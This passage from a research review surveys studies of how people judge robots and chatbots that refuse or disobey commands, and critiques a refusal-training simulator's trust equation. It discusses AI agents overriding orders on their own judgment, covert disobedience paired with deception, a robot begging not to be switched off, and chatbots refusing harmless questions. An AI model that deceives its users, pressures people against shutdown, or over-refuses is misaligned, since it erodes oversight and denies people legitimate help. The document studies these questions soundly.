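The refusing robot also said more than the other, giving its reason in a full sentence where the other replied "Okay". Two of the refusing robot's biggest leads on the TPS-HRI were for "provides appropriate information" (4.16 steps) and "provides feedback" (2.69), and these two items account for about half of its overall lead on that questionnaire. Some of the apparent benefit of refusing may therefore come from warning people. A third robot that said "Okay, but this will block an emergency exit" and then placed the pallet would help to separate the two effects.

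More than one experiment supports the main result. *Trusting a Disobedient Robot* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2025) had already reported higher overall trust in a robot that refused for a constructive reason. A follow-up, *Beyond Justification* (Briggs and Wasylyshyn, 2026), suggests that adding constructive elaborations to a refusal may raise trustworthiness ratings further. However, the participants in the warehouse study were Navy employees, and people who work under safety regulations may think better of a robot that cites a safety rule than other people would.

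A more serious limit is that the robot's refusal was right. When they published the warehouse study, Briggs and Wasylyshyn were collecting data on robots that overlook hazards or refuse without good reason. Mistaken refusals could be common even for an accurate robot, because most orders are harmless. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 orders are hazardous, and a robot refuses 95 per cent of those but also refuses 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It would correctly refuse nine or ten orders and wrongly refuse about 50. Roughly five in six of the refusals a worker saw would therefore be mistakes, whereas the people who read the vignette saw only a correct refusal.

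### Disobeying a doctor's order

The warehouse worker presumably didn't want to block an exit, but disobedience is more contentious when the person giving the order knows exactly what it involves. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) uses a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses to take medicine. The supervising doctor has told a nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it, since the patient may otherwise be in danger. However, the nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't absolutely necessary. The nurse then either medicates the patient by force or disobeys the doctor.

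In each of four experiments, participants read one version of the scenario and rated the nurse's decision on ten items, such as whether it was "morally right" or "inhumane". Overall, they approved more of nurses who disobeyed than of nurses who used force. They judged a robot that used force more harshly than a human who did, by about 0.6 to 1.0 points on a seven-point scale in the first three experiments, and the pattern was the same in the fourth. Robots and humans that disobeyed generally received similar ratings.

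These results are weaker evidence for disobedience than they may seem, because every nurse who disobeyed also respected the patient's wishes. Participants may have disliked forced medication, whoever ordered it. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect a general preference for humane treatment. A story in which the doctor says not to medicate the patient and the robot does it anyway would separate the two explanations. People would probably condemn that robot, which would show that they were judging what it did to the patient much more than whether it followed orders.

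In one experiment, Laakasuo and colleagues described some nurses as precise and praised by colleagues, and others as constantly making mistakes. Participants preferred a human nurse with a poor record to obey the doctor, by 0.35 points, but their preference did not reverse in this way for a robot with a poor record. This is weak evidence that people may accept disobedience from a robot that has made mistakes. However, the mistakes were in the robot's earlier work, and nothing in the story suggested that its disobedience was also a mistake.

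In another experiment, the patient either stayed the same or died of a sudden illness the next day. The story gave no causal link between the nurse's decision and the death, but participants approved of the decision less when the patient died, whether or not the nurse had obeyed. So an agent that refuses for good reasons could lose approval because of something it did not cause.

Approval is also different from trust. Laakasuo and colleagues measured trust in the nurses too, but kept those results for a later publication. In *Ethics 4.0* (2023), another study of human and robot carers facing such dilemmas, participants saw a carer who respected the patient's autonomy as warmer, but less competent and less trustworthy, than one who put the patient's health first. People may like an agent for respecting a patient's refusal and still prefer to depend on one that puts treatment first, so it is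 risky to count moral approval of a disobedient robot as evidence of trust in it.

Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, with an average age of 80, after reading them the version in which a robot used force. Many were so disturbed by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot about the robot. Others said a human nurse could at least ask the doctor what the order meant and explain it to the patient, whereas they imagined the robot as cold and impossible to negotiate with. The residents heard only about an obedient robot, so the interviews can't show how they would have felt about one that refused. But their answers suggest that an agent's ability to give and discuss reasons matters to the people it acts on.

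### Giving reasons for disobedience

An agent can explain a refusal by saying why it acted, or justify it by also identifying the norms or values that the action upheld. A warehouse robot could explain a refusal by saying that its camera had detected a door behind the pallet's destination. It could justify the refusal by adding that people must be able to get out in a fire. The distinction comes from Malle and Phillips, who reported in 2023 that justifications preserved trust in robots better than explanations did. According to Briggs and Wasylyshyn's summary of the work, people's trust in a robot also depends on whether its decision matches their own moral view.

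Agreement with the robot could explain much of the warehouse result, since few people would argue for blocking a fire exit. When a robot has to break one norm to keep another, however, some people will disapprove whatever it does. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments on such conflicts, with 3,596 participants in total. Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust more than explanations did, even among people who thought the robot had made the wrong choice. The paper proposes that people can blame a robot for a particular action and still believe it can make trustworthy decisions in general.

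The robot at the emergency exit justified itself by citing the safety regulations. No robot in that study refused without giving a reason, so the study provides little evidence about how people would react to a bare "Sorry, I can't do that".

Robots sometimes have several reasons to refuse an order. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) varied how badly an order violated a norm and how far it exceeded the robot's abilities, and asked people which reply they preferred. The researchers recommend that a robot always mention the norm, and in some situations also mention the practical obstacle. This makes practical sense in a warehouse, where a worker who is told only that a pallet is too heavy for the robot may send a stronger robot, even though the pallet would also block the exit.

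*I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain* (Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 156 people about human and AI teammates. Explanations increased trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order, but reduced trust in one that had lied. One plausible reason is that an agent that explains a lie confirms that it was willing to deceive, which also casts doubt on the explanation. Covert disobedience involves both disobeying and deceiving. If a warehouse robot says "Okay", puts the pallet somewhere else and later explains itself, the explanation may increase trust by accounting for the disobedience but reduce it by confirming the deception, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

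In *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution*, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025) studied conflicts between a person and a robot over how to carry out a task. People trusted the robot more when they had more control over the outcome, but the robot's explanations had no significant effect on trust. Explanations may have mattered less because the conflicts were not about right and wrong, or because people want control over a decision more than they want to hear the reasons for it. An agent that refuses to endanger bystanders cannot easily give its user that control.

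### What readers know that users do not

Readers of the warehouse vignette know that the exit is there, but the remote worker has only the robot's claim that it is. Readers therefore only have to judge whether the robot was right to refuse, which is much easier than deciding, as the worker must, whether to believe it. Readers of the nursing story likewise know that the patient can do without the medicine.

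Readers also have nothing at stake. The order in the warehouse story was part of a test with training pallets, so even the fictional worker lost nothing when the robot refused. In the nursing story, the robot disobeyed the doctor, and many readers probably put themselves in the patient's place. Because these ratings come from observers, they are probably a fair guide to what a safety manager would think when choosing between two robots, but a poorer guide to how someone feels after a robot refuses their own urgent request.

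Vignettes let researchers keep two stories identical except for one sentence, describe orders too dangerous to give, and recruit thousands of people cheaply. They could also bring the reader closer to the user's position. For example, participants could write their own order, receive only the robot's reply, and rate their trust before finding out whether there was an exit. Half could then learn that the robot was right and half that it was wrong, and everyone could rate their trust again. This would measure both how much people believe a refusal before it is verified and how much a mistaken refusal damages their trust. Briggs and Wasylyshyn themselves call for videos, face-to-face experiments, records of what people actually do, and tasks in which participants are more invested or vulnerable.

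### A simulated user based on scenario ratings

Developers who train robots by trial and error need a quick estimate of how a user would react to thousands of refusals. In December 2025, Kuzmenko and Shvai's *When Robots Say No* presented the Empathic Ethical Disobedience (EED) Gym, a simulator that provides such estimates. (The study of trust recovery described earlier has the same main title but is a separate work.) In the simulator, a simulated person gives a robot a series of commands, some of them risky. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse. It can refuse plainly, or with a neutral explanation, an expression of concern, or an offer of something safer.

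The simulator draws on a vignette study with 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Each read ten scenarios in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky command, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. For each scenario, Kuzmenko and Shvai randomly chose one of three responses. The robot either complied, gave an "empathic" refusal by saying it was worried about causing harm, or gave a "constructive" one by offering, for example, to fetch a dolly.

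| Response | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Unsafe compliance | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | 6.20 |

People clearly preferred either refusal to unsafe compliance, as in the warehouse study. Kuzmenko and Shvai describe constructive refusals as the most trustworthy, but a difference of 0.09 on a seven-point scale is too small to support a ranking without a margin of error. Participants didn't rate a plain refusal or a neutral refusal with an explanation, although the simulator includes both. They also never saw a robot refuse a harmless request, so the ratings don't measure how over-refusal affects trust.

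### The trust equation

Trust in the simulator is a number between 0 and 1 that changes after every command. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

**new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + a·S − b·V + c·E**

Here S is 1 if the outcome was safe, V is 1 if the robot caused a safety violation, and E is 1 if the robot refused with an explanation. Each is 0 otherwise. The numbers a, b and c set how much trust each event adds or removes, and λ is the fraction of trust lost at every step. A similar equation models the simulated person's mood, which falls after a plain refusal and rises after an empathic or constructive one.

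Suppose trust starts at 0.70, with λ = 0.10, a = 0.08, b = 0.40 and c = 0.10. These values are illustrative, not the simulator's own. The robot refuses one order without an explanation, refuses the next with one, and then obeys a dangerous order and causes harm. The definitions don't specify whether a refusal counts as a safe outcome, so the table shows both cases.

| Step | Calculation if refusals do not count as safe | Trust | Trust if refusals count as safe |
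|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Plain refusal | 0.9 × 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Explained refusal | 0.9 × 0.63 + 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Unsafe compliance with harm | 0.9 × 0.667 − 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The equation has no term for a plain refusal. On the first reading, trust falls at every step, so it falls just as much after a plain refusal as it would if nothing had happened. On the second reading, a plain refusal raises trust slightly. Neither reading matches the common idea that a curt refusal damages trust.

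Another problem is that the leak makes trust decay towards zero when there are no positive events. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that trust decays "toward baseline", but the equation contains no baseline. With the values above, trust of 0.70 would fall to about 0.24 after ten uneventful steps, but people do not usually lose most of their trust in a robot because it has been idle. Replacing the leak with a pull towards some normal level, such as 0.70, would fix this.

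Kuzmenko and Shvai also treat explanations oddly. They specify that at most one style of refusal is active at a time. Taken literally, this means an empathic or constructive refusal improves the simulated person's mood but does not receive the trust bonus for explaining. The bonus goes to the neutral explanation, which nobody rated, even though real participants found the empathic and constructive styles highly trustworthy. The simulator's code may handle this differently, since the names of the empathic and constructive styles both include the word "explain".

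Kuzmenko and Shvai's trust equation does not make over-refusal erode trust, although they start from the premise that it does. An explained refusal adds the same amount of trust whether the command was dangerous or harmless. If a robot refuses everything and always gives a reason, trust settles at c/λ, even if refusals do not count as safe outcomes. With the illustrative values, this is 1.0, the maximum. The robot does lose points for refusing in the separate score it is trained to maximise, so training still discourages it from refusing everything to some extent.

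Unsafe obedience has the opposite problem, because it lowers trust only when harm follows. If the robot lifts the overloaded crate and happens not to drop it, V is 0 and there is no penalty. Participants in both vignette studies reacted differently. They trusted the warehouse robot less after it blocked the exit, even though nobody was harmed, and they gave the robot in the crate scenario low ratings for taking the risk.

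### The refusal threshold

The simulator also has a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and rises when the simulated person has less trust or is in a worse mood. Kuzmenko and Shvai state that a higher threshold makes the robot more likely to refuse. But their simple rule-based robots refuse when the estimated risk is above the threshold, so raising it makes them refuse less often.

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − trust), ignoring mood. The threshold is then 0.52 for a person whose trust is 0.9 and 0.66 for one whose trust is 0.2. A robot that follows the rule would refuse a command with a risk of 0.6 from the first person and obey it from the second, which is the reverse of the stated intention. Changing the plus sign to a minus would make the equation agree with the text.

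Robots trained by trial and error do not have to follow this rule, because they learn how to respond to the threshold. But Kuzmenko and Shvai use the same threshold to grade whether a robot's refusals were justified. Under the grading as written, a dangerous command from a distrustful person is therefore less likely to count as one the robot should have refused.

### What the simulations found

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared robots that followed simple rules with robots trained by four versions of a standard learning method. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2 per cent of risky commands and ended with average trust of 0.16. The trained robots caused harm on 1.3 to 1.9 per cent when tested with the kinds of simulated people they had trained on, and trust was 0.94 to 0.99. With unfamiliar people and conditions, harm rose to 8.3 to 11.4 per cent, and trust fell to 0.46 to 0.58.

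The safest method in both settings was "masking", which prevents the robot from choosing to comply when the risk is high. Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their summary that masking "eliminates" unsafe compliance, but in their results harm occurred on 1.3 per cent of risky commands in familiar conditions and 8.3 per cent in unfamiliar ones. These figures also exclude every case in which the robot obeyed a risky command without causing harm.

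Taking away a trained robot's options to ask for clarification or propose an alternative lowered trust under unfamiliar conditions from 0.46 to 0.36 and raised harm from 9.9 to 12.5 per cent. This plausibly suggests that robots need options between obeying and refusing. Hiding the simulated person's mood from the robot lowered trust to 0.29. The finding that explained refusals "help sustain trust" is less informative, because the simulation's equation for trust adds trust whenever the robot gives an explanation.

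The results also reflect the lack of any penalty for unnecessary refusals. A simple robot that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold made 10.6 refusals per run, of which 91 per cent were justified, and average trust in it was 0.26. One trained robot made 19.2 refusals per run, of which 78 per cent were justified, and trust in it was 0.98. The trained robot was far more trusted even though it made about four unjustified refusals per run, compared with about one for the simple robot. It also caused much less harm, which explains part of the difference in trust, but a real person might well have minded the extra refusals.

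Kuzmenko and Shvai meant the simulator to produce a "balanced" trust level of about 0.70, not 0.98. During training, the robot loses points when trust strays too far above or below that level. They obtained 0.70 by averaging all the trust ratings in their vignette study, including those for unsafe compliance. If they had shown participants only the two kinds of refusal, the same method would have given about 0.86. The target therefore depends on the mix of good and bad responses in the study, and is a poor guide to how much trust any particular robot deserves.

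### Trust over time

The simulator produces curves of trust rising and falling over many commands, but the study did not track anyone's trust over time. Each participant rated a robot once per scenario, and Kuzmenko and Shvai assumed how those ratings would translate into changes from one command to the next. They describe the social outcomes as proxies and plan to test the simulator with videos and real robots.

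The other *When Robots Say No*, which did follow trust over time, found that an explanation helped trust recover later but did not reduce the initial fall. The equation gives the opposite pattern. If two people start with equal trust and one hears an explained refusal while the other hears an unexplained one, the gap between their trust levels is largest right after the refusal, at 0.10 with the illustrative values. If both then have the same experiences, the gap shrinks to 0.09, 0.08 and so on.

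A better equation might let an explanation change how quickly trust recovers. For example, a refusal might lower two people's trust from 0.70 to 0.50. If the person who heard no reason then regained 10 per cent of the remaining loss at each step, and the person who heard a reason regained 20 per cent, their trust after five steps would be about 0.58 and 0.63. To estimate the real rates, researchers would need to have an agent refuse people's requests, then ask the same people about their trust several times afterwards.

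## Experiments with robots that protest or reject a command

In the early 2010s, roboticists first ran experiments in which people had to insist on an order while a robot objected to it, something readers of a vignette never have to do. They wanted to know whether anyone would take a robot's objection seriously. By 2019 they had moved on to studying how a robot should phrase a refusal. The papers often mention that a clumsy refusal might damage trust, but the researchers mostly measured other things, such as whether people gave up, how comfortable they felt and how harsh the robot seemed.

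### The red tower

Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, reported three experiments with students at Tufts University and the Nao, a small humanoid robot. Each student first watched a robot place the last can on a red tower of drinks cans, raise its arms in triumph and say how proud it was. The student then gave spoken orders to knock down three towers, the red one and two in other colours. Students were told that at least one tower had to fall and that more would be better. An experimenter controlled the robot from outside the room.

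The robot obeyed every order from the control group. In the protest group, it objected three times to knocking down the red tower. It first pointed out that it had just built the tower, then said "But I worked really hard on it!", and finally said "Please, no!", knelt and made a sobbing noise. The students could not know that it would obey a fourth order. If they gave one, it walked slowly to the tower with its head down and knocked it over.

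In the first experiment, all ten students in the control group had the robot knock down the red tower, compared with six of the ten in the protest group. On a nine-point scale, comfort with giving the order averaged 8.5 in the control group and 5.0 in the protest group. Eight of the ten students in the protest group sent the robot to another tower after it objected, and the other two had left the red tower until last. In the protest experiments, some students tried to bargain with the robot, such as by offering to help rebuild the tower. One rebuilt a fallen yellow tower in front of the red one, hoping to trick the robot into knocking down both.

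The difference in comfort is clear, but the difference in behaviour is less certain. Briggs and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.043 from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test gives about 0.087, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

In the second experiment, the robot protested to all 13 students, and eight left the tower standing. (The paper's discussion section implies seven, but the averages it reports fit only eight.) In the third, the robot that took the orders had watched another Nao build the tower, and it protested on the builder's behalf. Seven of 14 students left the tower standing, so the protest seems to work even when the robot isn't defending something it built. The researchers did not test how people would react to an unjustified protest.

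Briggs and Scheutz did not report a measure of trust. In the first experiment, students rated the protesting robot as less cooperative than the obedient one (6.1 versus 8.7 out of 9) but much better at understanding (7.9 versus 4.1). The warehouse study found a similar contrast between competence and predictability a decade later.

### Appearance and voice

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues tested in 2014 whether people give in to a protest only because the robot looks human. The 27 students again gave the orders themselves. A Nao built the red tower, and then either a second Nao or a wheeled iRobot Create took the orders and made the same protests.

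| Who protested | Students | Left the red tower standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 10 | 0 |
| The Nao that built the tower, first experiment | 10 | 4 |
| The Nao that built the tower, second experiment | 13 | 8 |
| Another Nao, third experiment | 14 | 7 |
| Another Nao, appearance study | 13 | 4 |
| A wheeled robot, appearance study | 14 | 3 |

The robot's appearance made no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out an effect. Three students spared the tower for the wheeled robot, so at least eight of the 13 would have had to spare it for the Nao for the difference to be significant in the researchers' test.

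Altogether, 26 of the 64 students who saw a robot protest left the tower standing, compared with none of the ten in the control group. This makes it more likely that protests change behaviour, although the later groups had no control group of their own. The size of the effect is very uncertain. In two groups with almost the same set-up, in which a second Nao protested, 50 and 31 per cent of students left the tower standing.

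The next follow-up, *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015), tested whether the robot's voice was responsible. It concluded that a protest needs words but that the robot need not speak them aloud. In a later experiment, described in Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, 43 people worked with a Nao robot and were then supposed to switch it off while it begged them not to. Thirteen left it on, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot stayed silent.

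### Why stopping is not evidence of trust

A student who spares the tower has given up part of the task, possibly for reasons that have nothing to do with trust.

Seven students spared the tower in the appearance study, and six explained why. Five were worried about the robot's distress or uneasy about forcing it to go on. One of them wrote, "I felt too guilty having it knock down the red tower". The sixth doubted that the robot would ever knock the tower down, which seems closer to a loss of performance trust. Counting the spared towers would not distinguish this student from the other five.

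Beliefs about the robot's duties also mattered. Briggs and colleagues asked students whether the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower, on a scale from 1 (no) to 9 (yes). Students who spared the tower answered 3.9 on average, and those who did not answered 7.7. About half of all the students interpreted a similar question, on whether the robot was supposed to obey, as being about what its makers had designed it to do. A student who thinks of the robot this way can ignore its sobbing and still trust it completely to knock over cans.

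The students also had very little to lose by stopping. Briggs and Scheutz concede that few people would have spared the tower if they had been offered a large sum to knock down all three. Discomfort did not predict who would stop, since students who spared the tower reported about as much of it as those who persisted.

In the second and third experiments, students who spared the tower rated the robot as more cooperative (7.7 against 5.7) and less annoying (1.6 against 3.4) than those who persisted. The students who persisted heard more objections and saw the robot sob, so their less favorable opinion may be a result of persisting rather than the reason for it.

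The tower robot also told the students nothing they needed to know. People can heed a sobbing robot out of pity alone, but a worker who heeds the warehouse robot has to believe its report of an exit the worker can't see. Researchers could test trust by having the tower robot object that there is a glass behind the tower, and giving participants the option of spending half a minute walking round to look. Participants who took the robot's word without checking would be showing some trust in it, especially if they would have to pay for a broken glass.

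A robot that gets its way by arousing pity could also damage trust later. Briggs and Scheutz warn that such displays can distress people and could serve unethical ends. In their second experiment, a person controlled the robot remotely, and students who forced it to continue were more inclined to think so. A user who learns that the sobbing was scripted may well discount the robot's next objection, even one about a real danger.

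### Matching the reply to the offence

In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams argued that the face threat of a refusal, or roughly how much it stings, should be proportional to how wrong the request is. They tested this with 58 people recruited online, who watched videos and gave no commands themselves.

In the videos, a humanoid robot called Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. When one leaves to take a phone call, the other asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent player's wallet for money. Pepper either responds mildly, asking whether the student is sure about making such a request, or gives a strong rebuke, such as "You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!" Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated the harshness of each reply from 0 (not harsh enough) to 100 (too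 harsh), with 50 as the ideal.

*Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance* (Jackson, Williams and Smith, 2020) repeated the comparison with 118 online viewers, a different robot and a seven-point scale. The bracketed numbers in the table are Bayes factors from the 2019 study. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another, so a value near 1 is very weak evidence.

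| Request | Reply | Harshness, 2019 | Harshness, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right (1.4) | About right |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh (about 89,000) | Too harsh |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough (2.7) | Not harsh enough |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right (3.0) | About right |

In 2019, there was strong evidence only that a rebuke is too harsh a response to a small offence. The 2020 study confirmed this and also provided strong evidence that a mild question is too weak a response to a serious offence. Viewers always considered the rebuke harsher than the question, but they judged both replies less harsh when the request was worse, so the same reply can be too harsh for one request and suitable for another.

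Likeability followed a different pattern. In the 2019 study, the robot's average rating fell after all four combinations, but the drop was clear only when it rebuked the request for a hint (a Bayes factor of 96). Jackson and colleagues concluded that a robot that is unsure how serious a request is should prefer the milder reply. That protects the robot's likeability, but too soft a reply might seem to condone looking in a wallet. The 2019 study found no sign that the robot's reply affected viewers' opinions of whether it could permissibly comply. Briggs and colleagues suspect this is because neither reply implied that the robot might eventually agree.

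Neither study measured trust, although Jackson and colleagues expected a tactless robot to lose it. Neither included a video in which the robot obeyed, so the studies compare ways of objecting and cannot show how objecting compares with obeying. The face threat was also aimed at the student in the video. Viewers may think a would-be thief deserves a scolding, but the person scolded may disagree, and that person decides whether to use the robot again.

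### Male and female robots

Jackson, Williams and Smith were mainly interested in gender. They thought Pepper's voice and narrow waist made it seem female, which could have influenced the earlier results, because people often judge blunt speech more harshly from a woman. They therefore used a Nao and presented it as either Bob or Alice, with a matching voice and blue or pink subtitles. They also varied whether a man or a woman made the improper request.

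The effect on likeability depended on all five factors in combination: the request, the reply, and the genders of the robot, the person asking and the viewer. Men tended to like Bob more after he rebuked someone and Alice less after she did. Women tended to prefer a robot that refused someone of its own apparent gender. However, Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences between individual pairs of conditions within these two patterns.

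Viewers also considered the robot too polite when it refused a man. The researchers had predicted that people would think less of a robot for refusing a man than for refusing a woman, but found roughly the opposite. After seeing the results, they suggested that people more readily hold men responsible for wrongdoing and see women as needing protection. The 118 viewers were split across eight combinations of genders, with only about 15 people in each, so the gender results are best treated as ideas for a larger study. The finding about harshness draws on all 118 viewers and agrees with the earlier experiment.

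### Direct but polite

The mild reply in the Battleship videos was also indirect, since the robot asked a question and left the student to infer its disapproval. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) examined directness with 31 people from a university, who gave the commands in person. Each participant played "Riley", whose teammate Sam had left the room, and made improper requests to a robot with a face and a voice. The most serious request was for Sam's payment code, and the least serious was for help with a harmless prank.

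The robot had four kinds of reply, and each participant met all 16 combinations of request and reply:

- **Blunt:** "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable."
- **Formal:** an apology, followed by a reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things".
- **Chummy:** a reply that starts "Hey friend" and jokes that Riley is trying to get them into trouble.
- **Vague:** "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say."

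Participants considered the blunt and formal replies more appropriate and more likely to be effective than the chummy and vague ones. The results did not show that matching the strength of a reply to the offence was always better. Mott and colleagues therefore proposed "bounded proportionality", under which a robot should adjust the severity of its reply to the offence but use only direct language.

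The original sample was small and came from an engineering university, so Mott, Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment online in 2026 with 200 people, who each watched four videos (*We Don’t Ask Such Things*). They found stronger evidence for the same preference. In written comments, participants described indirect replies as uncanny or irritating.

These results change the advice that a robot should prefer a mild reply when in doubt. The formal reply is polite but makes the robot's objection clear. The robot at the emergency exit refused in much the same way. Some viewers who thought Pepper's question was too weak for the wallet request may have wanted a clearer answer more than a harsher one.

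Neither study included a question about trust. The 31 people who played Riley were more like real users than the online viewers were, but a laptop showed them what to ask for, so they lost nothing they had wanted when the robot refused.

### Moral and practical reasons

A robot may be both unwilling and unable to do what someone asks. Suppose Alice tells a robot to fetch Bob's backpack so that she can try to guess the password on his computer, and the robot's arms are too weak to lift it. If the robot mentions only its weak arms, Alice may conclude that it would have helped her if it could. She may think it can carry a backpack if it says only that breaking into Bob's computer is wrong. Giving both reasons avoids these misunderstandings but takes longer, and the practical reason may make the moral one seem less important.

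In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues tested which reasons people want to hear when a robot rejects a command. The 97 participants, recruited online, watched videos and gave no commands themselves. In each video, someone tells a Nao robot to push a cup onto a sleeping woman, drop it on her or throw it at her. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. The robot's stated chance of failing is 10 per cent for pushing, 50 per cent for dropping and 100 per cent for throwing, so only throwing is impossible.

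Each participant saw three of the nine possible requests. After each request, they watched the robot refuse in four ways and chose the refusal they preferred, which produced 291 choices.

| Reason given in the preferred refusal | Choices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral and practical | 126 | 43% |
| None ("I cannot do that") | 20 | 7% |
| Practical only | 13 | 4% |

Almost nine in ten choices included the moral reason. Participants who wanted only that reason often felt the robot's throwing ability should not affect whether it throws coffee at someone. Those who wanted both reasons hoped to learn what the robot could do, or thought the person giving the command would stop asking once they knew it was impossible.

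These choices support Hanson and colleagues' advice to always give the moral reason, but offer little guidance on when to add the practical one. People were not clearly more likely to want both reasons for a harder task, such as throwing, than for an easier one, such as pushing. Out of 97 choices at each level, people chose both reasons 37 times for pushing, 47 for dropping and 42 for throwing, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no effect. The wrongness of the request made no difference either, but the experiment included no nearly innocent request, since even the version with the empty cup scored 4.7 out of 7 for wrongness.

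The practical reason was also less useful to the participants than it would be to a real user, because the researchers had told them before the videos that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and throwing nearly impossible. As one participant pointed out, a user without that information might wrongly rely on the robot to throw something into a bin. Hearing the practical reason would then lower the user's performance trust to the right level. Hanson and colleagues did not measure trust and left the effects of the different refusals on it to future work.

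## Experiments with chatbots that refuse

Showing a chatbot's refusal to hundreds of people online costs little, so chatbot experiments have compared more kinds of refusal than most robot studies have. Some also include a reply that complies with the request, which the Battleship videos lacked.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of four styles of denial: a brief one with no reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and a "diverting" one that steers the user towards something else. One study covered requests the chatbot was technically unable to fulfil, and another covered requests its maker's policies ruled out. People found the brief denials the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant, and generally appreciated the diverting ones.

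### Five replies to a doubtful question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapted three of these styles and added partial compliance, in which the chatbot gives general information on the topic but withholds the specific thing requested. It also included full answers for comparison.

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each used four chatbots, one each for dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with a harmless motive and one with a malicious motive that the researchers supplied. For "How do vaccines work?", the harmless motive was a medical student's assignment, and the malicious one was a speech falsely claiming that vaccines don't work. In one group, the chatbots answered the questions with harmless motives and refused the others. In the other group, they did the reverse. Everyone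 therefore saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings on seven-point scales.

The first row of the table gives the average ratings for full answers, and the other rows show how far each reply's ratings differed from those averages.

| Reply | What the chatbot does | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | Gives a specific, usable answer | 5.52 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
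| Partial compliance | Gives general information and doesn't mention holding back | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |
| Explained refusal | Declines and gives a reason | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | Declines and offers something related | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Direct refusal | Declines in a few words | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |

Average satisfaction was about 2.1 after a direct refusal, near the bottom of the scale, and 4.1 after partial compliance, just above the midpoint. Giving a reason for the refusal recovered less than a quarter of the satisfaction that a direct refusal lost. Offering help with a related topic satisfied people about as much as giving a reason, so they seem to have wanted information on the question they had asked.

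### Why the assigned motive mattered so little

In the main analysis, the user's motive explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into how chatbots refuse and less into detecting users' intent.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. The paper's regression results can be combined to give approximate average satisfaction for each reply and motive.

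| Reply | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A malicious motive lowered satisfaction with full answers by about 0.3 points and raised satisfaction with the four refusals by an average of about 0.4. Half the replies were full answers and half were refusals, so the two effects cancelled out and overall satisfaction averaged about 4.2 for both motives. By the same calculation, people with a malicious motive judged a direct refusal about one point more ethically appropriate than people with a harmless motive did. Participants took their motive into account, but the kind of reply affected their ratings far more.

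These averages contradict another of the paper's claims, that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. That claim rests on a regression with separate terms for the reply, the motive, their combination, and whether the reply was appropriate for the motive. The reply and the motive completely determine whether the reply was appropriate, so the regression has no unique way to divide the effect among its terms. A single term therefore means little on its own, although the terms still add up to the right averages.

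The best predictor of satisfaction was how well the reply matched the participant's expectations about what the chatbot should share. But participants rated both in the same short survey, and asking whether a reply matched their expectations is close to asking whether they were satisfied with it.

The choice of questions also limited how much the motive could affect participants' reactions. Zheng and colleagues deliberately used questions that look harmless without context, such as "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?", and the chatbots never learned the motive. Even someone pretending to write a misleading diet advert could see that refusing to answer this question made no sense. Most of the refusals would have looked like over-refusal to anyone who saw only the question, so the experiment is weak evidence about how people react when a chatbot refuses an openly dangerous request. Participants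 were also role-playing. The researchers could not confirm that they stayed in role, and a refusal did not stop anyone from doing something they really wanted to do.

### How reward models scored the same replies

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores possible answers so that the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues used five reward models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as an LLM judge, to evaluate the five kinds of reply. They used their own harmless-looking questions and 440 others that look harmful but can be innocent in context.

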